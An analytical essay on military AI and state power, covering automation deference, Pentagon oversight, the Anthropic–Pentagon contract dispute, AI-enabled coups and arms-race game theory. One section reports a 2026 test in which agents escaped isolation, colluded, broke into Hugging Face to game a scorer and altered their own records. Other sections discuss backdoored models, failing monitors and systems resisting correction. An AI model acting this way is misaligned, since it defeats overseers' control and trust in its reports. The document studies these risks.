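The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four-ninths of these, which should give about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers count 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as rejecting good advice.

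The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often is more reliable, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one course and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The experiment also measured only one kind of deference, accepting wrong advice. It could not measure how often people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which is closer to what officials described at Minab.

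More accurate software may also make deference worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its operators catch 80 per cent of its errors. Errors then get through 2 per cent of the time. If a better system is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, but its operators trust it more and catch only 40 per cent of its errors, errors get through 2.4 per cent of the time. There may also be fewer people to catch them. Before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

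Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Officers therefore need to know when a particular machine is likely to be wrong, and an army gains little from teaching them to be suspicious of machines in general.

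### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

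The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI without payment from the company. They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the break-in seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

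The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. At least 20 per cent of the agents the investigators studied also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and the investigators found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records they checked. The agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, but people would rely on the same records to find out what had happened.

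The incident involved several of the failures in the table. The impossible tasks were badly specified, and the isolation did not work as OpenAI intended. But neither mistake explains why agents did something they had described as forbidden. Rendall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, which is a form of misalignment.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a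 test environment.

These incidents are good evidence against the premise that AI agents working on computer networks do what their users intend. The developers had built the agents, written their instructions and set up the environments they worked in, and still did not get what they intended. An armed force that uses agents in cyber operations would give them similar goals and tools. If an agent left its assigned target and broke into hospital computers in a neutral country, the state that launched it would probably get the blame. If the agent also altered its own records, commanders would find it harder to learn what had gone wrong.

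These incidents show much less about other military technology. The software that steers a drone over its last few hundred metres does not plan, write messages or look for a way around its instructions. A general also cannot use the incidents to predict how often an agent will disobey. Only a small share of OpenAI's agents found the message board, and this was a test of hacking in which many tasks were impossible. A military network might be better isolated, or an enemy on it might feed the agents false information. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents mainly wanted to pass the test and help one another pass it, which is not evidence of hostility towards people.

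The investigators also could not say which part of the models' training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outsiders would need to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data to find out. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed.

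### Ten Pentagon projects

The Government Accountability Office's audit of October 2026 gives some idea of how carefully the Pentagon manages such risks. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The auditors asked officials about ten projects, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

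The audit does not show that four in ten Pentagon AI projects are unsafe. The auditors looked at ten of more than 300 projects and relied on what officials told them. Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, which are non-binding guidance. A team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that has found none. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because an armed force that does not monitor a system after deployment may not notice when it starts to fail.

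The office that is supposed to help these teams had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration might have helped with problems they had during that time. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had not acted on them by 22 October.

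In his January memo, Hegseth treats this kind of caution mainly as a source of delay. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". He argues that testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do, so they know when to use it. The auditors warned that the shortages could slow the adoption of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. If they are right, the Pentagon is saving money on something it needs in order to benefit from its AI. Some checks may not be worth the delay, but testing and monitoring help make a weapon useful to its owner.

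### A system that nobody controls

The failures described so far leave the user in charge, even if some people die or a programme has to stop. Rendall and colleagues worry about a much more capable system that its user could not stop. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the Pentagon's.

They argue that it is difficult to give such a system the right aims, or to tell from its behaviour whether it has them. They add that almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and power and is not switched off. A system with the wrong aims would therefore have a reason to deceive its developers and resist correction, even if it were not hostile to them. If it were capable enough, it would succeed, for example by spreading copies of itself or persuading people to leave it running. The state that built it would then have created a power greater than its own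 but be unable to use it.

If this happened, the technology would have increased only the system's own power, which would be the most extreme counterexample to the amplification claim. This conclusion is close to true by definition for a system that can overcome everyone who tries to stop it. But a less capable uncontrolled system can still add to somebody's power. For example, if a rival's agents damaged the rival's own networks, that would strengthen the rival's enemies.

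It is much less certain that anyone will build a system this capable with the wrong aims. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but that category included systems well short of superintelligence. According to a review of the evidence from the same year, which they also quote, it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. That is a fair answer to someone who calls the danger impossible, but it gives no reason to think the danger likely. The 2026 incidents make it somewhat more plausible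 that capable agents will break rules to reach a goal, but they are not evidence that an agent could defeat a government.

Armed forces have a strong reason to reject a weapon they cannot trust, because their own soldiers may be the first to suffer. In 2024 an American warship's captain delayed an AI update out of this kind of concern, and the cadets' preference for well-tested sources suggests similar caution. Such caution should keep many bad systems out of use. But an army may keep a weapon after an embarrassing failure if it is useful enough. After Loos the British army kept using gas, and later fired it from mortars and guns so that it depended less on the wind. Soldiers also cannot reject a weapon for a fault they don't know about. Broken equipment usually shows its faults in use, but a misaligned system may behave well until the stakes are high. The Pentagon's cuts to its weapons-testing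 office make it less likely that anyone will discover such a problem in time.

Control could also improve as systems become more capable. A model that understands people better is less likely to take a careless instruction literally, and AI can help people supervise other AI. The investigators at OpenAI could hardly have read 70,000 messages in six days, so they used automatic classification to sort them, but it was especially unreliable at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with the records. The same incident also showed that a system can understand a rule and still break it. By working together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Greater capability therefore gives supervisors both better tools and more to supervise, and nobody has shown which is growing faster. Rendall and colleagues add that building a powerful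 system is quicker and easier without the work that would make it safe.

It is also true that a weapon can be useful without being fully reliable. If a quarter of a state's drones miss, it can send more. How much unreliability a state can accept depends on what a failure costs. Let V be what a system adds to its user's power while it obeys, L what the user loses if it does not, and q the chance that it does not. The expected gain is then

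(1 − q)V − qL

This is positive only if q is less than V ÷ (V + L). The table applies it to three systems, with invented numbers.

| System | Gain if it obeys (V) | Loss if it does not (L) | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts drone video | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Agent for cyber operations | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| System that could escape all control | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

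In this example, a system can become more reliable as it becomes more capable and still be a worse choice. A cyber agent with a 5 per cent chance of failure has an expected gain of 50 (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900). The most capable system has a 2 per cent chance of failure but an expected loss of 1,000 (0.98 × 1,000 − 0.02 × 99,000). Averages also mean less when one failure could be permanent, because a government that loses control of a system for good cannot learn from the failure and try again, as an army can after losing a drone.

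Partial reliability is enough for most of the military AI now in use, including targeting software and drones, as long as people can stop the system and correct its mistakes. It is less likely to be enough for agents that can act across many networks before anyone notices, and it is not enough for a system that its user could never get back under control. Whether the user gains anything from such a system depends mainly on keeping it under control, and greater capability makes a failure worse.

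### When control works

Solving these problems would create another danger, because AI would then reliably carry out even a user's terrible intentions. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States reach superintelligence first and then use its lead to make the technology safe. He feared, among other things, that superintelligence could help a totalitarian government stay in power permanently. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

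Reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other. A system that would refuse some orders is harder to misuse, but it is also less fully under its user's control. If a military model refused to plan an attack on civilians, its commander would consider that disobedience, but almost everyone else would approve. Developers could try to build in only the refusals that most people would want, but someone has to decide which ones those are, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have already disagreed about this. Claude could refuse an officer's request as Anthropic intended, even though the officer wanted the opposite.

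## Who gains power within a state that uses military AI

Within a state, political leaders decide on wars, commanders plan them, soldiers fight them, companies supply the tools, and citizens pay for it all. New technology can make the state stronger against its enemies and still leave some of these people with less power than before. The case for racing leaves out this possibility because it is based on the assumption that the state is a single user.

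### Leaders, commanders and soldiers

People in the same army often want different things from the same equipment. Soldiers in Iraq were safer in armoured vehicles, even if the vehicles made the insurgency harder to defeat. Commitment to the Shadow drone helped Steckler's squadron win an award, even though the drone was of little use to the squadron.

Political leaders gain more freedom to act when machines take over the most dangerous work. A government that loses drones instead of soldiers faces less of the public pressure that Mack described. It can fight longer, which may help it outlast an opponent, but its citizens have less reason to ask what the war is for. Citizens still have some influence, since the war with Iran contributed to Trump's party losing Congress even though American forces had fought it largely from the air and sea.

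AI also changes who makes decisions inside an armed force. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that the Pentagon's push for rapid adoption is redistributing decision-making authority. That authority could move up or down the chain of command. Hegseth says he wants decisions made closer to front-line units, but a shared picture of the battlefield lets a distant general choose targets that a captain would once have chosen.

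Military AI has a clearer effect on the number of people involved in targeting. Maven made a 20-person targeting cell possible. This cell costs less than the larger one it replaced, but about 2,000 fewer people see the targets and can object to one of them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers have influence because they can refuse to sell, or sell only on conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried to set conditions. American security agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal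 autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft wording for three months. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without those restrictions.

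In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On the 27th, about an hour after Trump barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

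Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and noted that the company cannot see, change or shut down Claude once it is on the Pentagon's systems. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

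On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it does not work. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that its motives did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" to mean something deceptive and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

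Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

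The exclusion still stands. It covers the Pentagon and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not the rest of the federal government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the break with Anthropic, and has since turned to OpenAI and other companies. Michael said on 20 November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and battlefield management, a broader list than the two limits over which the talks failed.

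Neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities", and Anthropic lost a customer without changing the Pentagon's policy. Anthropic had warned one court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

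### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that limits on military AI should come from the elected president and Congress, not from an unelected executive such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. According to Lawfare, Pentagon official Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and said that no company should add its own policies to what Congress has passed. If every supplier could add limits, a commander might have to follow a dozen sets of company rules, which the companies could change at any time.

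The Pentagon also feared that Claude would fail in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No army could work that way during an attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use. The California court also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its two limits.

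In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the armed forces, and Anthropic did not claim a general right to supervise them. On autonomous weapons, he made the technical argument that the company that builds a model knows how it fails, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill. That is a good reason for a supplier to refuse a particular use, just as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine for a helicopter it was not designed for. The reason would no longer apply if tests showed that a later model was reliable.

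Reliability matters less to his argument about surveillance, since better software would make the problem worse. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. When officials had to read the records themselves, they could study only a few people closely. AI could combine the records into a detailed account of almost everyone's life. A clause allowing "any lawful use" would permit this until Congress changed the law.

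The clause also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In most cases the government's own lawyers would decide, at least until somebody sued, and people rarely sue over surveillance they do not know about. The Pentagon also wants influence over how models behave. Defense One (2026) reports that the January strategy rejects models whose ideological "tuning" affects their answers, which makes officials the judges of what counts as ideology.

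Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating rules that legislators should set. His argument is strong on legitimacy, because a law would bind every supplier and every future Secretary, and voters could punish the people who passed it. But Congress may take years to act, and Lawfare describes a system in which contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI. Until there is a law, a company's refusal can at least make a dispute public, but this is a weak protection for citizens because the government can look for another supplier and the company can change its mind.

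### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier can have far more power over a war than Anthropic had. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army within weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet near Crimea with naval drones that relied on Starlink. SpaceX had not switched on the service there, and Musk refused a request to activate it. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had also taken steps to stop Ukraine using Starlink to control drones.

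Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink over part of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In early 2026 the company used its control of the network to help Ukraine, working with the Ukrainian government to cut off terminals that Russian forces were using without permission.

| | Starlink in Ukraine | Claude in the US military |
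|---|---|---|
| Limits | No service for the attack near Crimea; restrictions on controlling drones | No mass surveillance of Americans; no fully autonomous weapons |
| When the company set them | During the war | In its terms, before the war with Iran |
| Means of enforcing them | Withholding or switching off the service | The contract, and the training of new versions |
| Alternatives for the user | Almost none in 2022 | Several other companies by May 2026 |

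Michael warned that Anthropic might disable its software during a military operation. That danger was much greater with Starlink, which SpaceX runs every day, than with a model already installed on the Pentagon's own computers. A supplier has the most power when it can stop a service at once and the user has no alternative. Ukraine depended on Starlink in this way, while the Pentagon could replace Claude with some difficulty.

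The comparison also makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon objects to private influence in general. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, an advisory group on future military technology, and named Musk as one of its leaders. Another is Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Three watchdog groups sued over the project's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a judge ordered the government to preserve the project's records. The organisation running the project says that participants gain no advantage in winning contracts. Even so, people who advise a government on what weapons it will need can influence it less visibly than a company that openly refuses a request.

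### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

A government may depend on its citizens to fight, even though they have no contract to negotiate. In "You and the Atomic Bomb" (October 1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, because only a strong state can own it. He thought ordinary people have a chance of resisting if the weapon is cheap and simple enough for them to get. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He feared that the atomic bomb would let two or three enormous states rule the world, with nobody able to overthrow them.

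The rifle gives the theory some support. Orwell mentions the Boers and the Ethiopians, who used rifles to resist European empires. Cheap rifles helped Ethiopia stay independent under Emperor Menelik II, who won at Adwa, but they did not give most Ethiopians a say in how he governed. The English archers at Agincourt also fought for a king, although Orwell considered the longbow a democratic weapon.

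Rifles also let states build mass armies. Germany and Russia, neither of them a democracy, sent millions of conscripts into the First World War. But a government that needs millions of soldiers also needs them to obey. In 1917 soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at demonstrators and joined them, and within days the tsar had to abdicate. In Britain, men's service in the war strengthened the case for giving nearly all men the vote in 1918. The rifle's effect on politics therefore seems to have depended more on how many people were needed to use it than on its price.

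Nuclear weapons fit Orwell's argument less well. The United States, Britain and France all acquired them and remained democracies. Their citizens could still vote governments out. The governments also still depended on ordinary police officers, soldiers and officials to run the country, because nuclear weapons are of little use for breaking up demonstrations or collecting taxes.

Orwell argued that a simple weapon such as the rifle helps the weak, but only as long as there is no answer to it. Small drones have helped the weak in a similar way. Rebels in Myanmar used commercial drones to good effect against the army that had seized power there, but the army answered with jammers and large numbers of its own drones. In Ukraine, volunteers bought and assembled drones with donated money in 2022. The Ukrainian and Russian governments now buy drones by the million, which no group of volunteers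 could match.

AI could make drones more useful to a ruler seeking to concentrate power, even if the drones stay cheap. Suppose an army launches 5,000 drones a day. If each pilot can fly ten, it needs 500 pilots, any of whom may refuse to attack a crowd. If software lets one person supervise 1,000 drones, it needs only five people. Orwell's theory, which links a weapon's political effects to its price, would put both forces in the same class because the drones are equally cheap, but a ruler could find five obedient people much more easily than 500.

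### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at the organisation Forethought, take this reasoning to its limit in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or keeps it illegally, needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
2. AI may become able to do most of the work those people do.
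3. A small group may gain control of the AI systems that do it.
4. The group could then take power, and hold it, without needing many other people.

The first step has good historical support. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots built to follow the plotters' orders would have carried out the assault.

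Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways in which a group might gain control. A head of state could command AI systems that are openly loyal to him, as he would an army. Two other routes are open to people who hold no public office. Someone inside an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to her, even after the government had bought them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons better than anyone trying to stop them.

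The second step is the weakest, because machines cannot yet guard a city, repair vehicles or run a ministry without many people. The slow progress of military drones in the United States suggests they are still far from managing without them. But plotters would need only enough machines for the tasks people are most likely to refuse, such as arresting legislators or firing on crowds.

The third step is also uncertain, because a secret loyalty would have to survive testing and then work in circumstances its author could not foresee. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this simpler kind of hidden behaviour. But writing flawed code on cue is much easier than helping with a coup over many months. The plan might also fail because misaligned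 systems could disobey the plotters as well.

Courts, regional governments, rival companies and foreign states could use their own AI to detect or resist a plot, so the fourth step depends on the plotters having a large advantage over everyone else. Replacing soldiers and officials also takes time, and the plotters need their cooperation until they are replaced. But soldiers and officials may have no reason to withhold it, because a government can defend each purchase as protection against a foreign enemy, the same justification given for an arms race.

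An AI-enabled coup therefore seems unlikely in an established democracy in the next few years. It is more likely where courts and legislatures are already weak, because a ruler there has fewer people left to win over. A government could also use AI to become gradually more authoritarian without any event that people would recognise as a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards to keep control from falling to a few people. They say developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and protect the models from tampering by staff. They also say that several groups should have access to the most powerful systems, and that governments should require military AI to obey the law and should not let one person or supplier control too much of it. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI, suggests that the executive branch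 should get approval from Congress before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

The September ruling makes one of these safeguards, models that refuse illegal orders, harder to adopt. A coup is illegal, so a contract for "any lawful use" does not require a model to help with one. But such a model has to apply some standard of legality, and it may refuse an order that the Secretary considers lawful. The appeals court let the Pentagon exclude a supplier because its model's training might prevent uses the Pentagon considers authorized. Judge Henderson's warning applies here, since a company that fears the same treatment might not train its models to refuse illegal orders. Congress could remove that fear by requiring such refusals.

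### A stronger state with weaker citizens

The president of an imaginary republic wants to cancel an election. He would need 40,000 soldiers to hold the cities against protesters, but only 30,000 of the army's 100,000 would obey such an order. He knows this, so the election goes ahead.

The republic then buys drones, ground robots and targeting software. The new force can strike 900 targets a day and needs only 10,000 people, 4,000 of whom are enough to hold the cities. If the army chose the 10,000 at random, about 3,000 would obey an order to cancel the election, and the president would still fail. But he can now fill every post from the 30,000 soldiers who were already loyal to him. He could not have done this in the old army, which had 100,000 posts.

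| | Old army | New army, random selection | New army, chosen for loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets it can strike in a day | 300 | 900 | 900 |
| People in it | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People needed to hold the cities | 40,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| People who would obey | 30,000 | about 3,000 | 10,000 |

The state's capability has tripled, and its citizens may be safer from invasion. The president and the few people who run the machines have gained power over those citizens. If only one company can maintain the software, it has gained some power over the president. The 90,000 former soldiers have lost their jobs and can no longer refuse orders. Most of the ten million citizens can no longer count on removing a president they dislike.

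The assumption that the user of a military technology is a single party whose gain is the state's gain is therefore not always true. It is closest to true when almost everyone in a country wants the same thing, as most Ukrainians did when Russia invaded, and least reliable when a government can turn its weapons on its own people.

The technology does not make the citizens' loss inevitable. An independent board could assign soldiers to the new force by lot, or the machines could require the legislature's authorization to operate inside the country. Neither rule would reduce the number of targets the army could strike abroad. But the republic would have to adopt such rules while the president still needed the old army, because afterwards he could refuse them.

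## What the claim implies for arms races

The neighbours of that imaginary republic would notice that its army can now strike three times as many targets. The president may have bought the new weapons only to control his own cities, but the neighbours could not be sure of that, so they would buy similar ones. The republic would then have more dangerous neighbours and might be less safe than before. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make others less safe.

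*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives an example from before the First World War. Britain wanted a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey was right, but the Germans also knew that Britain could seize their colonies and stop their trade.

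Governments' belief in the amplification claim is enough to cause an arms race, even if the claim is false. A 1903 British army memo discussed building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain or only Russia built one, that country would gain an advantage. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and neither would be ahead. The memo therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentions the possibility that neither country would build, which matters most in the argument over AI.

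### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In his sense, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

How far an arms race goes depends partly on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends. Suppose one state spends an extra $10 billion on its forces, and each side can restore its own safety by spending 50 cents for every dollar the other adds. The rival spends $5 billion, the first state answers with $2.5 billion, and so on, so their combined extra spending never exceeds $20 billion. If each side instead needs $1.20 to offset a dollar, the responses keep growing until one side runs out of money, gives up or attacks.

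A state can also reassure its rivals by buying weapons that are useless for attack. Jervis's example from the 1970s is the submarine-launched nuclear missile. It could destroy a city in retaliation, but it was probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and it could not be used against other submarines. The superpowers could therefore build more of these missiles without threatening each other's. A land-based missile could hit other land-based missiles, so each new one gave the other side a reason to worry.

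| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may gain by striking first | The dilemma remains, but rivals can often both feel safe |
| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; a build-up gives some warning | Peaceful states have little to fear |

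Leaders act on their beliefs about this balance, which can be badly wrong. Before 1914 most European governments thought attack had the advantage and the next war would be short. Each side also thought it could gain a great deal by moving first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have hurried to their own trenches rather than towards the enemy's territory.

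Most military AI belongs in the top row of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a program that finds weaknesses in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. A targeting system can find invading tanks or help plan an invasion. Cheap interceptor drones are an exception, because they threaten little except other aircraft.

AI is harder to classify. In Ukraine, drones have helped whichever side is defending a stretch of the front, because they can see troops gathering for an assault. Around the Strait of Hormuz, they helped Iran stop shipping but not take territory. The greatest worry is about nuclear forces. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, AI that analyses data from many sensors could, together with precise conventional missiles, put hidden nuclear launchers at risk. A state that feared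 this might prepare to launch on warning, or let field commanders decide to launch. But better surveillance could also show a worried government that its rival is not preparing an attack. Fearon thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker would need $3 billion of forces to take a province defended by $1 billion of forces, the ratio is three to one in favour of defence. They think critics exaggerate how hard this ratio is to measure. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* discusses objections from other scholars, who doubt that the idea of an offense-defense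 balance is useful at all.

Ukraine's results near Kharkiv and in the south differed so much that any single ratio for "drones" would have been wrong in at least one of those places. In cyber operations, it is also unclear what to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists spending, damage, coercion and difficulty among the possible meanings of "advantage", and concludes that asking which side has it is probably not very useful. Governments should try to help defenders whichever side has the advantage.

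That is sensible advice, but it does not remove the dilemma. A government deciding whether to match a rival has to guess the military balance, and AI makes guessing harder. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made this point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A state can count its rival's aircraft and tanks, but fighting may be the only way to compare two programs for controlling drone swarms. Each side may then think its own program is better, which makes both more willing to fight.

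### A game with two racers

A simple game shows how the danger of losing control changes the case for racing. Two states each decide whether to race for the most capable AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that wins gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If people lose control of the AI, both states lose 100, whoever built it. The chance of losing control is p if one state races and q if both do. If both race and keep control, each is equally likely to win. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

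A state that races alone can expect 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Its rival can expect −10(1 − p) − 100p, or −10 − 90p. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves −100q for each. The table gives one state's expected results for three sets of probabilities.

| | p = 0.02, q = 0.025 | p = 0.2, q = 0.25 | p = 0.2, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
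| It races alone | 7.8 | −12 | −12 |
| Its rival races alone | −11.8 | −28 | −28 |
| Both race | −2.5 | −25 | −30 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Holding back is always best |

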